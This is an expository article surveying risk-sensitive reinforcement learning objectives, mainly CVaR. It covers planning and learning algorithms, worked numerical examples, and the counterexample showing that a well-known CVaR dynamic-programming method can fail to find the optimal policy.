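# Risk-sensitive and CVaR-based reinforcement learning as an approach to AI safety

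## Objectives that replace the average return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. This is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The return is the total reward of one run, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because transitions are random, the same policy can yield different returns on different runs.

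Standard reinforcement learning is risk-neutral, meaning that it looks for the policy with the highest mean return, E[R]. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the mean with another risk measure, a rule that turns the whole distribution of returns into one number. It does so because a policy with a good average return can still lead to an occasional disaster. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) begins its review of the field from this point.

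Suppose policy A returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −50 with probability 0.05, while policy B always returns 6. The mean of A is 9.5 − 2.5 = 7, so a risk-neutral agent chooses A, and one run in twenty returns −50. A designer who dislikes this could assign the bad outcome a return below −70, which would give B the higher mean. Risk measures are for designers who doubt they can set that number correctly, or who care about bad runs beyond their effect on the mean.

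### Penalising variance

One long-established alternative subtracts a penalty for spread:

maximise E[R] − λ·Var[R]

The variance-penalised objective comes from Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory. Sobel brought variance into MDPs in 1982 with equations for the variance of the discounted return, and recognised that standard planning methods could not optimise it. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) introduced learning algorithms for two related objectives. The first maximises the mean subject to a ceiling on the variance, and the second maximises the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation. Tamar and colleagues chose these criteria because investors already use them and people seem to understand variance well. Tamar and Mannor (2013) then gave a method for the penalised objective in *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms*.

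In the first example, the penalty works as intended. A has a variance of 171, so with λ = 0.2 it scores −27.2, against 6 for B. But the penalty can also rank a better policy lower. A policy C that returns 6 or 20 with equal chance never does worse than B and does much better half the time, yet its variance of 49 reduces its score to 13 − 9.8 = 3.2, below B's 6. This happens because variance counts returns above the mean as well as those below it. García and Fernández list this fault and another, that variance can understate rare but severe losses.

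The same example shows why planning becomes hard. If the agent under C could commit to throwing away 14 units of reward after a lucky start, its return would always be 6 and its score would rise from 3.2 to 6. But once it has received the 20, no variance remains, and discarding reward only lowers its return. The best action therefore depends on what might have happened on other runs, whereas dynamic programming, the standard planning method, works backwards and picks the best action in each state by looking only at what follows. *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (2014) notes that under most risk criteria, not just variance, the optimal policy is no longer a fixed rule from current state to action, or is intractable to compute, or both.

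Tamar and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes two choices, each worth +1 or −1. Deterministic policies reach totals of −2, 0 and 2 with no variance, but any mean in between requires a random choice and therefore some variance. Because the attainable pairs of mean and variance do not form a convex set, an algorithm that improves a policy step by step can stop at a local optimum, which is all their methods guarantee.

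### Guarding against the worst case

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to draw the field's attention to the problems of the expected value, and proposed to rank policies by the worst return that can occur under them:

maximise over policies the minimum of R

In one of Heger's examples, one policy has a mean return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ, while another returns 310 + 2γ every time. Most people would give up one unit of average return to raise the worst case by 266. Heger also introduced Q̂-learning, a counterpart to Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q̂(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and after every step replaces it with the smaller of two numbers: the old estimate, and the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state, so the estimates never rise.

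That ratchet makes the method extremely pessimistic. Suppose policy D returns 10 except for a one-in-a-million chance of returning 5. The rule ranks D below B, which always returns 6, because D's worst case is 5. In 2003, Gaskett tested Q̂-learning on a simulated cliff with random slips and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), also judged the criterion typically too restrictive.

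Robust MDPs apply worst-case reasoning to a different kind of doubt. Here the designer does not know the transition probabilities exactly and writes down a set P of plausible ones; the agent then maximises the mean return under the least favourable member p of the set:

maximise over policies the minimum over p in P of E_p[R]

If the chance of disaster under A lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10, the robust value of A is 9 − 5 = 4, and B is the better choice. This criterion still averages over chance outcomes within a run. It is pessimistic only about the model, and how pessimistic it is depends on how wide a set of models the designer specifies.

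### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson proposed in 1972 to pass the return through a utility function before taking the average. With u(R) = 1 − exp(−aR) and a > 0, each further unit of return adds less utility than the one before, so losses weigh more than equal gains. Maximising the mean of u is the same as maximising the certainty equivalent, the sure return that the agent would accept in exchange for the gamble:

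−(1/a) · log E[exp(−aR)]

For small a, this is approximately E[R] − (a/2)·Var[R], so García and Fernández classify the approach among methods that equate risk with variance. Unlike a variance penalty, however, the exact objective always assigns higher utility to a higher return. At a = 0.1, policy C therefore correctly ranks above B, with a certainty equivalent of 10.7. Risk aversion also stays the same at every level of wealth, which matters for the 2026 proposal to make AIs risk-averse about their own resources.

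The criterion's main weakness is that its coefficient, a, is hard to choose. Policy A is worth 6.53 at a = 0.005, which beats B, but only 5.97 at a = 0.01, which loses to B, and −20.5 at a = 0.1. Few designers could say which value of a matches their own attitude to risk, and Tamar and colleagues gave this as a reason for staying with variance. García and Fernández add that optimal policies under the criterion can change over time and that it is hard to combine with model-free learning methods. They still call it the most popular and best analysed framework in risk-sensitive control.

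### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Heger had a remedy for the gloom of the worst case: disregard returns so bad that their combined probability lies below some threshold α. Finance has a similar quantity, value-at-risk (VaR), the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

VaR_α(R) = the largest r for which P(R ≥ r) ≥ 1 − α

At α = 0.1, the VaR of B is 6 and the VaR of A is 10, since A returns 10 in 95 per cent of runs. The disaster falls entirely within the worst tenth of outcomes, which VaR leaves out, so the VaR of A would still be 10 if the disaster returned −50,000 instead of −50.

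Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean return over that worst fraction. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, made it practical for investment portfolios. They worked with losses; for returns, their formula becomes

CVaR_α(R) = max over w of { w − (1/α) · E[max(w − R, 0)] }

The CVaR is the largest value, over all targets w, of w minus 1/α times the average shortfall below w. VaR is a target that attains this maximum. For A at α = 0.1 the best target is 10, which gives 10 − 10 × (0.05 × 60) = −20. For B the CVaR is 6. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula makes CVaR tractable to optimize. VaR can have many local optima as a function of portfolio positions, whereas their expression is convex in the common cases, and with sampled scenarios the problem often reduces to linear programming.

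The figure of −20 is the mean of the worst tenth of A's outcomes. That tenth contains all the disasters, which are 5 per cent of runs, and another 5 per cent of runs that return 10, so the mean is (0.05 × −50 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.1 = −20. Averaging everything at or below the VaR would give 7, and averaging everything strictly below it would give −50. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn against both shortcuts, because CVaR may have to split the probability of a single outcome. The 1999 paper avoided the problem by allowing only continuous distributions; Rockafellar and Uryasev dealt with it in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

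Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that CVaR equals the mean when the risk level α is 1 and approaches the worst case as α falls to 0. They also proved that CVaR can be interpreted as robustness to errors in the model. For policy A, the CVaR is 10 − 3/α for α ≥ 0.05, so policy B has the higher CVaR when α is below 0.75.

| Policy | Mean | Mean − 0.2 × variance | Worst case | Exponential utility (a = 0.1) | VaR (α = 0.1) | CVaR (α = 0.1) |
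|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, or −50 with probability 0.05 | 7 | −27.2 | −50 | −20.5 | 10 | −20 |
| B: always 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: 6 or 20, equal chance | 13 | 3.2 | 6 | 10.7 | 6 | 6 |
| D: 10, or 5 once in a million | ≈10 | ≈10 | 5 | ≈10 | 10 | ≈10 |

CVaR handles A and D sensibly but only ties B with C, because it ignores all returns outside the tail, including good ones. Adding some weight on the mean breaks the tie. The way CVaR treats D also has a drawback, since at α = 0.1 a one-in-a-million return of −50 would barely lower the score either.

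Sarykalin and colleagues also argue for VaR. Its estimates are statistically more stable than those of CVaR, and when the tail is poorly modeled, a measure that disregards the tail may perform better on new data. This argument is reasonable for a trader whose heavy losses tend to reverse, but it is much weaker when the tail contains the event the designer wants to prevent.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sound measure of financial risk should have. In terms of returns they are:

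- If one gamble never returns less than another, its score is no lower.
- Adding a sure amount to every return raises the score by exactly that amount.
- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- The score of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate scores, so pooling creates no extra risk.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all four properties. The variance penalty violates the first, as policy C showed. A standard deviation penalty can violate it too, since C, whose standard deviation is 7, scores below B once the penalty's weight exceeds 1. Exponential utility violates the third. At a = 0.005 it ranks A above B by 6.53 to 6, but doubling every reward puts B ahead by 12 to 11.94. An engineer who rescales rewards during training, as is common, would therefore unintentionally change the agent's attitude to risk. Exponential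 utility still satisfies a weaker property, that a mix of two gambles never scores below the worse of them. *Convex and coherent risk measures*, by Föllmer and Schied, classes measures of this sort as convex.

VaR violates the fourth property. If policy A is run three times independently, each run has a VaR of 10 at α = 0.1, for a sum of 30. But the chance of at least one disaster across the three runs is 14 per cent, so the VaR of the total is −30. An agent that checks each gamble separately by VaR can therefore approve all of them even though the same rule would reject the total. David Heath, a mathematician who helped propose the four properties, concluded that relying on VaR can discourage diversification.

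A coherent risk measure need not be cautious at all, since the mean is itself coherent. The coherence properties also concern a single gamble, whereas an agent acts over many steps and learns along the way. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, found that this raises questions that do not arise over a single period.

### The place of these criteria in safe reinforcement learning

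In 2015, García and Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. They split the first group into worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria (exponential utility and weighted sums of return and risk), constrained criteria, and "other optimization criteria". The last category included VaR and CVaR, along with other criteria borrowed from financial engineering. The one CVaR learning algorithm they discussed had been shown to work only on an MDP with 14 states.

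A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, placed this line of work under safe exploration, the problem of learning about an environment without doing damage. "Risk-Sensitive Performance Criteria" is the first of six approaches it lists. The entry describes objectives that are "better at preventing rare, catastrophic events" than expected total reward, and mentions optimizing worst-case performance, keeping the probability of very bad performance small, and penalizing variance. It does not mention CVaR by name. The agenda adds that nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks, but that some of them should carry over.

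Classifying this line of work under exploration overstates how much a new objective can protect an agent during training. An agent that must learn from experience which states are disastrous has to visit some of them first, and García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments, only external knowledge can prevent those visits.

The field has since shifted mainly to constraints. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes modified objectives as early work and the constrained MDP as the prevalent formalism. In a constrained MDP, the designer defines a separate cost, such as 1 for every crash, and the agent maximises its mean return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d. With d = 0.01, policy A is inadmissible and the agent chooses B. The designer has to specify the harm in advance, which a risk measure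 on the return does not require. The standard constraint also limits only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it while causing frequent small harms or a very rare enormous one.

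## The case for planning with CVaR, and the error in its best-known algorithm

The strongest reason to plan with CVaR is robustness. Chow and colleagues proved that a policy with a high CVaR also withstands errors in the model used to plan it.

Their argument rests on a second way of writing CVaR, its dual form:

CVaR_α(R) = min over ξ of E[ξ·R], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ is the multiplier that an imaginary adversary applies to each outcome's probability. Policy A returns −50 with probability 0.05 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the adversary may multiply any probability by up to 10, so it can raise the chance of the −50 return from 0.05 to 0.5. This lowers the mean to −20, which is A's CVaR.

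Chow and colleagues extended this to a run of many steps. The adversary changes the transition probabilities at every step, and the product of the multipliers along any complete run may not exceed 1/α. The lowest mean return the adversary can force is the CVaR of the original return. So if the true probability of every run is at most 1/α times its probability in the model, the true mean return is at least the CVaR.

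The shared budget makes this much less pessimistic than the usual robust MDP or iterated CVaR, where the worst can happen at every step. At α = 0.1, an adversary who makes the first transition 5 times as likely can raise the probability of the rest of the run by at most a factor of 2.

The equality holds only if the adversary can use the history of the run. Toss a fair coin three times, let the return be the number of heads, and set α = 1/2. The worst half of the eight equally likely sequences consists of TTT, HTT, THT and TTH, so the CVaR is 3/4. To force that mean, the adversary has to double the probability of these four sequences and reduce the probability of the others to zero. After a head and then a tail, the third toss must be tails, but after two tails it must stay fair. An adversary who sees only the previous toss cannot tell these cases apart, and one who fixes the bias of each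 toss in advance cannot bring the mean below 1. Chow and colleagues write each multiplier as a function of the time, the current state and the next state. Their result is therefore correct only if the state records the part of the history that matters, in this case the number of heads so far.

The guarantee also doesn't cover events that the model treats as impossible. The adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

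### Planning with a running risk level

Finding the policy with the highest CVaR is harder than computing the CVaR of a given policy. Dynamic programming stores only one value for each state, which is enough for the mean because the mean of the whole is an average of the means of its parts. Static CVaR, the CVaR of the whole run's return, is not an average of the CVaRs of its parts. In the coin example, each toss has a CVaR of 0 on its own, so working backwards gives 0 instead of 3/4.

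The planner can also choose the wrong action. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a run starts with equal chance in one of two states. The second state always returns 200. In the first, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that returns −100 or 400 with equal chance. With α = 0.5, a planner that looks at the first state alone takes the sure 0, because its CVaR is 0 and the gamble's is −100. But the gamble is better over the whole problem. With the sure 0, the worst half of all runs return 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half is an equal mix of −100 and 200, so the CVaR is 50.

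The right choice in the first state thus depends on how much of what happens there belongs to the worst half of all runs. Chow and colleagues tried to capture this by state augmentation, adding the current risk level y to the state. It begins at α and changes with every transition. They started from a decomposition by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, which expresses the CVaR of a fixed policy through the CVaRs of what follows, each at its own risk level. They then inserted a choice of action at every step:

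V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, y·ξ(s′)) }

The multipliers ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/y and average to 1. When the agent arrives in s′, its risk level becomes y·ξ(s′), the share of the outcomes following s′ that belong to the tail. The level rises towards 1 after a bad transition, so the agent acts more risk-neutrally, and falls towards 0 after a good one, where only the worst case counts.

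The method solves the equation by value iteration, which starts with a guess for V and repeatedly updates it by inserting it on the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ. Since y is continuous, the method stores V at a limited number of risk levels and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues interpolate y·V(s, y) instead of V itself, because y times the CVaR at level y is piecewise linear in y when the return has finitely many values. The adversary's problem then becomes a linear program. They claimed that the interpolation error vanishes as the risk levels move closer together, and that one computation yields the best policy for every starting state and every α.

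The method is also needlessly cautious on lucky runs. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives an example at α = 0.1 in which the adversary raises the probability of one transition from 0.1 to 1. The other transition, which the agent will experience nine times out of ten, gets a weight of 0, and after it the method plans for the worst case. This caution doesn't improve the CVaR, because any behaviour that keeps those runs out of the tail leaves the CVaR unchanged. The paper proposes maximising the mean on such runs while preserving the optimal CVaR.

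*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) had shown that CVaR itself allows carelessness on the same runs. In its example, the agent can leave for good with a reward of −0.5, or wait with a reward of 0 and an even chance each time of falling into a state that gives −1 per step. With two steps, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, waiting twice and waiting once before leaving both have a CVaR of −0.4, because the worst half consists of the runs that fell into the bad state at the first step. The two plans tie even though leaving on the last step gives up reward for no benefit.

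### The grid-world test

Chow and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle crossing a map of 64 by 53 cells, with 80 obstacles and, by their count, 3,312 states. Each move cost 1 and had a 5 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the run. They used 21 risk levels and a discount factor of 0.95, and the computation took about two hours.

To test robustness, they planned one policy with α = 0.11 and one risk-neutral policy on the original map, then ran both on 20 altered maps, 20 times each. In the altered maps, each obstacle had a 50 per cent chance of being moved to a neighbouring cell.

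| Policy | Failed runs out of 400 | Mean cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (α = 1) | over 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR (α = 0.11) | 5 | 18.878 |

The failure rate fell from over 30 per cent to just over 1 per cent, while the cost of successful runs rose by 4 per cent. That 4 per cent understates the detour. Start and destination are 48 cells apart, so the costs must be discounted, and at this discount factor the difference is roughly ten extra moves on a route of about fifty. The detour is still modest given how many crashes it avoids.

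However, the theorem about the adversary does not explain this result. If an obstacle moved into a cell that was free on the original map, a crash there had probability zero in the model, and multiplying that probability by any factor leaves it at zero. The CVaR policy survived because it kept a wider distance from obstacles. A risk-neutral agent with a crash penalty well above 40 might have done the same, but the experiment did not include one.

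### The counterexample

Eight years later, Hau and colleagues proved that the method can fail to find the best policy. They credit comments from Chow with inspiring the work. Their proof uses an example with a single decision. Each run starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, the agent chooses between a safe action that returns 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second always returns 10.

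At α = 0.5, the worst half of runs under the safe action all return 0, so its CVaR is 0. Under the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20 per cent of all runs that return −50 and another 30 per cent that return 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. Choosing at random between the two actions cannot improve on the better one. The highest attainable CVaR is therefore 0, but the equation of Chow and colleagues gives 4.

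An example with α = 0.5 and two equally likely starting states shows the error. The adversary can give the first state any weight from 0 to 1, and in this example that weight is also the agent's risk level when it arrives there.

| Weight on the first state | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | Lowest over all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | −14 | 4 | 40 | −14 |
| Safe action | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
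| Better of the two at each weight | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 | 4 |

A real agent must commit to one policy, and that policy's CVaR is the lowest number in its row. The best policy has the highest CVaR, which is 0. The algorithm instead uses the bottom row, where the agent picks the best action for each weight. If the adversary puts all the weight on the first state to punish the safe action, the agent switches to the gamble and gets 40. No real policy can do this, because the weights are only used to calculate the CVaR and the agent never observes them.

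In mathematical terms, Chow and colleagues swapped a maximum over policies with a minimum over weights. In general only an inequality holds:

max over policies of (min over weights) ≤ min over weights of (max over policies)

The decomposition of Pflug and Pichler remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy, because there is no maximum to swap. Adding more risk levels does not help find the best policy. The value 4 is the exact solution of the equation when y may take every value between 0 and 1, so a finer grid only approximates the wrong number more closely. VaR does not have this problem, because its decomposition takes a maximum over the weights, and swapping the order of two maxima does not change the result.

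In this first example the two actions tie at the decisive weight of 0.6, so the algorithm might still pick the safe one. In the earlier example, with a sure 0, a gamble between −100 and 400, and a second state worth 200, the algorithm always chooses wrongly once there is a third action, a larger gamble with the highest mean of the three. At α = 0.5 it returns a CVaR of 100 and chooses either the sure 0 or the larger gamble, both of which have a true CVaR of 0. It never chooses the smaller gamble, which has the best available CVaR, 50. Within the first state alone, at each risk level, one of the other two actions is at least as good. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and can arise at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

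The error also affected work after the 2015 paper. Hau and colleagues list five later papers whose claimed or conjectured optimality they refute, along with an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

### Risk levels that contradict each other

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explained where the overstatement comes from. In the three-action example, the algorithm's policy takes the sure 0 in the first state if the risk level is at most 0.5, and the larger gamble otherwise. Starting from α = 0.5, the algorithm calculates that the adversary will leave the probabilities unchanged, so the level stays at 0.5 and the agent takes the sure 0. But then the worst half of all runs are exactly those that pass through the first state. All of their outcomes belong to the tail, so the correct risk level there is 1, and at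 that level the policy would have gambled.

Godbout and Durand prove that the value reported for a policy equals its true CVaR if and only if some set of risk levels avoids every contradiction of this kind. Otherwise the reported value is too high, which makes the policy look safer than it is. A policy that ignores the risk level cannot produce the contradiction, which gives a second proof that evaluating such policies gives the correct CVaR.

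The reported value is also correct for some policies that use the risk level. For example, a policy that takes the smaller gamble at levels of 0.5 and above, and the sure 0 below, has a reported value and a true CVaR of 50. It is the best policy for α = 0.5, but the algorithm chooses the one with the incorrect reported value of 100.

Even a repaired algorithm could not guarantee a single policy that is optimal for every α. In the same example, the sure 0 is best at α = 0.25, the smaller gamble at 0.5 and the larger gamble at 0.75, yet the correct risk level on reaching the first state is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level would have to take three different actions given the same inputs. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend separate policies for separate starting levels. They leave open how often these contradictions occur in practice.

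### The method that remains correct

Bäuerle and Ott had already published a sound method in 2011. It begins with the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, which writes CVaR as a maximum over targets w. Maximising over policies as well gives

max over policies of CVaR_α(R) = max over w of { w − (1/α) · min over policies of E[max(w − R, 0)] }

This step also swaps the order of two operations, but both are maxima, so the order doesn't affect the result. For a fixed w, the inner problem is to minimise an average, which ordinary dynamic programming can do once the state includes how much of the target remains. After a reward r, the remaining target becomes (w − r)/γ. At the end of the run, the agent receives a penalty equal to any shortfall from the target, discounted back to the start. The last step is to search for the w that gives the highest score.

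This gives the right answer on the first counterexample. With w = 10, the second state meets the target. In the first state, the safe action falls short by 10 and the gamble by 0.4 × 60 = 24 on average, so the safe action is better. The score is then 10 − 2 × (0.5 × 10) = 0, whereas the gamble would have scored −14, its true CVaR. Every target from 0 to 10 gives a score of 0, and all others give a lower score.

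An agent that follows this method also stays consistent over time. Bäuerle and Ott point out that if the agent keeps the target and updates it for rewards received, the rest of the original plan remains optimal at every later step. An agent that recomputed its CVaR from scratch at each step, always with the same α, could abandon its original plan.

The drawback is the amount of computation. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, but the range of possible targets depends on the rewards and the length of the run, and the number of distinct reward totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The growth is slower in the 2015 grid world, where every move carries a penalty of 1, so the remaining target depends only on the starting target and the number of moves made. Over the 200 steps that Chow and colleagues treat as the effective horizon, this gives 662,400 combinations (3,312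 × 200) for each starting target, compared with 69,552 (3,312 × 21) for the risk-level method. The score can also have several peaks as w varies, so the search has to cover the whole range of w.

In return, each update is a plain average and doesn't require solving a linear program. In Bäuerle and Ott's construction, only the final search uses α, so one table of shortfalls for all targets works for every α. Godbout and Durand describe the method as limited to one starting risk level, but that applies only when an implementation solves for a single target.

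### What is left of the 2015 experiment

The crash counts are still valid because they came from simulated runs of the finished policies. The difference between 5 failures and more than 120 is real whether or not the theory behind the planner is right. But the error removes the justification for claiming that the policy for α = 0.11 has the highest CVaR attainable on that map, or that it achieves the value the planner computed for it. The counterexamples prove that such errors can happen, but not that one happened on this map.

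Anyone using the algorithm can check the planner's figure by running the finished policy many times on the original map and averaging the worst 11 per cent of returns. The link between CVaR and robustness still holds, because it concerns a policy that is already fixed. It applies to the policy's true CVaR, which the simulation estimates, and not to the planner's possibly inflated value.

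## The case for learning risk-averse policies from samples

Planning requires the transition probabilities, which nobody knows for most real systems. If the designer can run the system or a simulator of it, the agent can learn from the returns it observes instead. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derives a way to optimize CVaR from these returns, and the only probabilities it needs are those the agent's own policy assigns to actions. The method also scales to problems with too many states for a table, such as Tetris.

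### The CVaR policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods give the policy adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and improve them in small steps. For CVaR, one step goes as follows:

1. Run N episodes (complete runs) with the current policy and record their returns.
2. Sort the returns and take the αN-th lowest as an estimate v of the value-at-risk.
3. Discard every episode that returned more than v.
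4. For each remaining episode, find the change in θ that would make its actions more likely, and multiply it by R − v.
5. Average the results and move θ a little in that direction.

In symbols, summing only over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ v:

∇CVaR_α ≈ (1/(αN)) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − v) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The factor Rᵢ − v is never positive, so each step makes the actions of the worst episodes less likely. Other actions gain probability only because those actions lose it. If α = 0.05 and the five lowest returns out of 100 are −50, −20, −10, −5 and 0, then v is 0 and the factors equal those five returns. The algorithm discards the other 95 episodes, and the fifth-worst has a factor of zero, so only four episodes determine the step.

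An ordinary policy gradient can subtract any constant from the return without changing the expected step, but the CVaR gradient must subtract the value-at-risk, v, because a change of policy also changes which episodes fall in the tail. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary formula to the worst episodes can give an arbitrarily large error. For example, if all returns are positive, that formula makes the actions in the worst episodes more likely.

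Because v is an estimate, the step has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues proved that the method converges to a local optimum when returns are continuously distributed, provided the number of episodes per step keeps growing, however slowly.

In their Tetris test, clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16, which rewards players for letting the board fill up so they can clear several lines together. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 episodes per step, the CVaR agent accepted a lower average score in exchange for higher scores in its worst 5% of games. It avoided deep wells, the narrow empty columns that score well when filled but raise the board in the meantime. At α = 0.01 with 200 episodes, only two episodes per step fall in the tail. Importance sampling, which oversamples bad games and uses weights to correct for it, more than doubled the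 speed of learning in that setting.

A designer may prefer to maximize the average return while limiting CVaR. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, gave policy-gradient methods for this problem. The methods update the policy, the estimated value-at-risk and the penalty for breaking the limit at three different rates. The limit applies to the average cost over the worst cases, whereas the usual constrained MDP limits the average cost over all cases.

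### What caution costs in data

Part of this waste is unavoidable for any algorithm. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, measured the cost of learning by regret. In each episode, regret grows by the difference between the best attainable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy in use. With S states, A actions, K episodes and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they proved that every algorithm has, on some MDP, an expected regret of at least the order of

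√(S·A·K / α)

Dividing by K gives the average regret per episode. An agent therefore needs at least on the order of S·A/(α·ε²) episodes to push this average below ε. The factor 1/α is 20 at α = 0.05 and 1,000 at α = 0.001.

The proof compares two slot machines with similar chances of paying out. For example, at α = 0.05, one machine pays 1 with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.96. The worst 5% of plays on the first machine all pay 0, so its CVaR is 0. On the second machine, one fifth of the worst 5% of plays pay 1, so its CVaR is 0.2. A difference of one percentage point in the probability of a payout, which takes many plays to detect, therefore produces a large difference in CVaR.

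Wang and colleagues also built an algorithm on Bäuerle and Ott's method of tracking a target. Its regret matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, if returns have a continuous distribution whose density never gets too small. Otherwise they guarantee only a regret bound of √(S·A·K)/α, under which the number of episodes needed grows by a factor of 1/α², or 400 at α = 0.05. These figures omit constants, but they show that a designer who lowers α for safety must supply much more data.

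### Blindness to success

Discarding the best episodes can also stop learning altogether. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard demands a payment averaging 32. The payment averages 6.4 over all episodes, so the short path has the higher mean return. But it averages about 76 in the worst 5 per cent of crossings, so the long path is better at α = 0.05.

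The agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient never learned the long path. It took that path in up to half of all training episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5 per cent. In most training steps, all of the worst episodes were ones where the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target, and each returned −32. The threshold v was therefore also −32, so every factor R − v was zero and the policy did not change.

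Using more episodes per step does not help. Suppose 25 per cent of episodes share the same lowest return, α is 0.05 and each step uses 400 episodes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of training escaping this situation within a million steps is below one in ten million.

Their remedy has two parts. The risk level starts at 1, where all episodes count, and falls to α over the first 80 per cent of training. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions produce bad returns, such as a guard who appears often or imposes a large penalty, and generates more of them. In the maze, the agent learned the long path when both parts were used. With only the falling risk level it took the short path, and with only the sampler it remained blind to successful episodes.

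The combination also did well in two other simulations. In a driving task at α = 0.01, it cut the CVaR cost by 28 per cent, while the standard CVaR gradient did worse than a risk-neutral agent even on CVaR. In a server-allocation task, it ran five servers by default and added more at peak load, whereas the standard CVaR agent always ran eight.

The sampler needs control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. The designer must also decide which conditions to vary, which requires some of the prior knowledge that learning from samples was meant to replace.

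### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning uses every episode to estimate the whole distribution of returns for each action in each state, rather than only the mean. The agent can store this distribution as, for example, ten quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The quantile at level 0.05 is the value that 5 per cent of returns fall below.

After each step, the agent forms a sample of the return by adding the reward to γ times a randomly chosen quantile of the next state. It then adjusts its estimate of each quantile, raising the estimate for level τ by a small amount times τ if the sample lies above it and lowering it by the same amount times 1 − τ if the sample lies below. These adjustments balance when a share τ of samples lies below the estimate, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. The CVaR at α = 0.2 is roughly the average of the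 two lowest quantiles.

In 2018, Dabney and colleagues proposed using the distribution of returns to choose actions by a risk measure instead of the mean. If the measure is CVaR, the agent chooses the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR in each state. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that the 2018 work did not examine the theoretical properties of the resulting policies.

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) used the same rule but added a way to explore. For actions the agent has rarely tried, the method moves probability from the lowest returns to the highest possible return. This makes those actions look attractive, so the agent tries them before it has learned to be cautious. In simulations of machine replacement and of treatment for diabetes and HIV, the method found good CVaR policies faster than simpler exploration did. Keramati and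 colleagues recommend it for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

### Static and iterated CVaR

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that choosing the action with the highest CVaR at each step can result in a policy that optimises neither static nor dynamic CVaR.

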